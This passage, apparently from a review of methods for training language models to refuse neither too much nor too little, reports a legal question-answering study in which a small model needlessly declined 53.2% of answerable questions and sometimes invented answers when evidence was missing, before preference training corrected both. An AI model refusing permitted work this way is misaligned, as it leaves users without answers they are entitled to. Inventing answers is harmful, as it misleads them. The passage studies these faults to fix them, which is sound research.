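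DCR contrasts requests rather than answers, as DPO does, so it also doesn't directly support using induced refusals. But it suggests why training on answer pairs alone may not be enough. If the model can barely tell two requests apart, training it to refuse one conflicts with training it to answer the other. The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extracts the harmless parts of harmful requests and builds new harmless requests around them. Training on 248 of these reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 general instructions.

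### Both faults in one model

The same model can refuse too much or too little depending on a single instruction. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, gave Llama 3.2 1B questions about Australian law. They asked each of the 150 test questions once with the document that answers it and once with an unrelated document. The questions are harmless, but the model should decline to answer when given the unrelated document because the evidence is missing.

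When instructed to decline if the document was insufficient, the model declined 87.3% of the time with the unrelated document, but also 53.2% of the time with the correct one. When Maniyar and colleagues removed the instruction, the model almost always answered from the correct document, so it had already been able to find the answers. With the unrelated document, it sometimes replied in its own words that the information was missing and sometimes invented an answer.

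They then used DPO on 1,918 questions, pairing each question once with the correct document and once with an unrelated one. With the correct document, the chosen response was the reference answer and the rejected response was a fixed sentence declining to answer. With the unrelated document, the two were swapped. A model that always declined or never declined would get half of the pairs wrong.

| Document supplied | Declined before DPO | Declined after DPO |
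|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Unrelated | 87.3% | 99.3% |

Both faults nearly disappeared, which is the best result here for correcting the two together. However, neither kind of rejected response was an induced error. One was a refusal sentence supplied by the developers, and the other was the correct reference answer, which the model might never have produced from an unrelated document. The developers could instead have used the model's own errors from the earlier experiment, with its needless refusals under the instruction as rejected responses for the correct document and its invented answers without the instruction for the unrelated one.

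The test is also easier than real legal work. The model can succeed by noticing that a document is about a different case, while a lawyer's harder problem is often that a document is about the right case but lacks the one fact in question.
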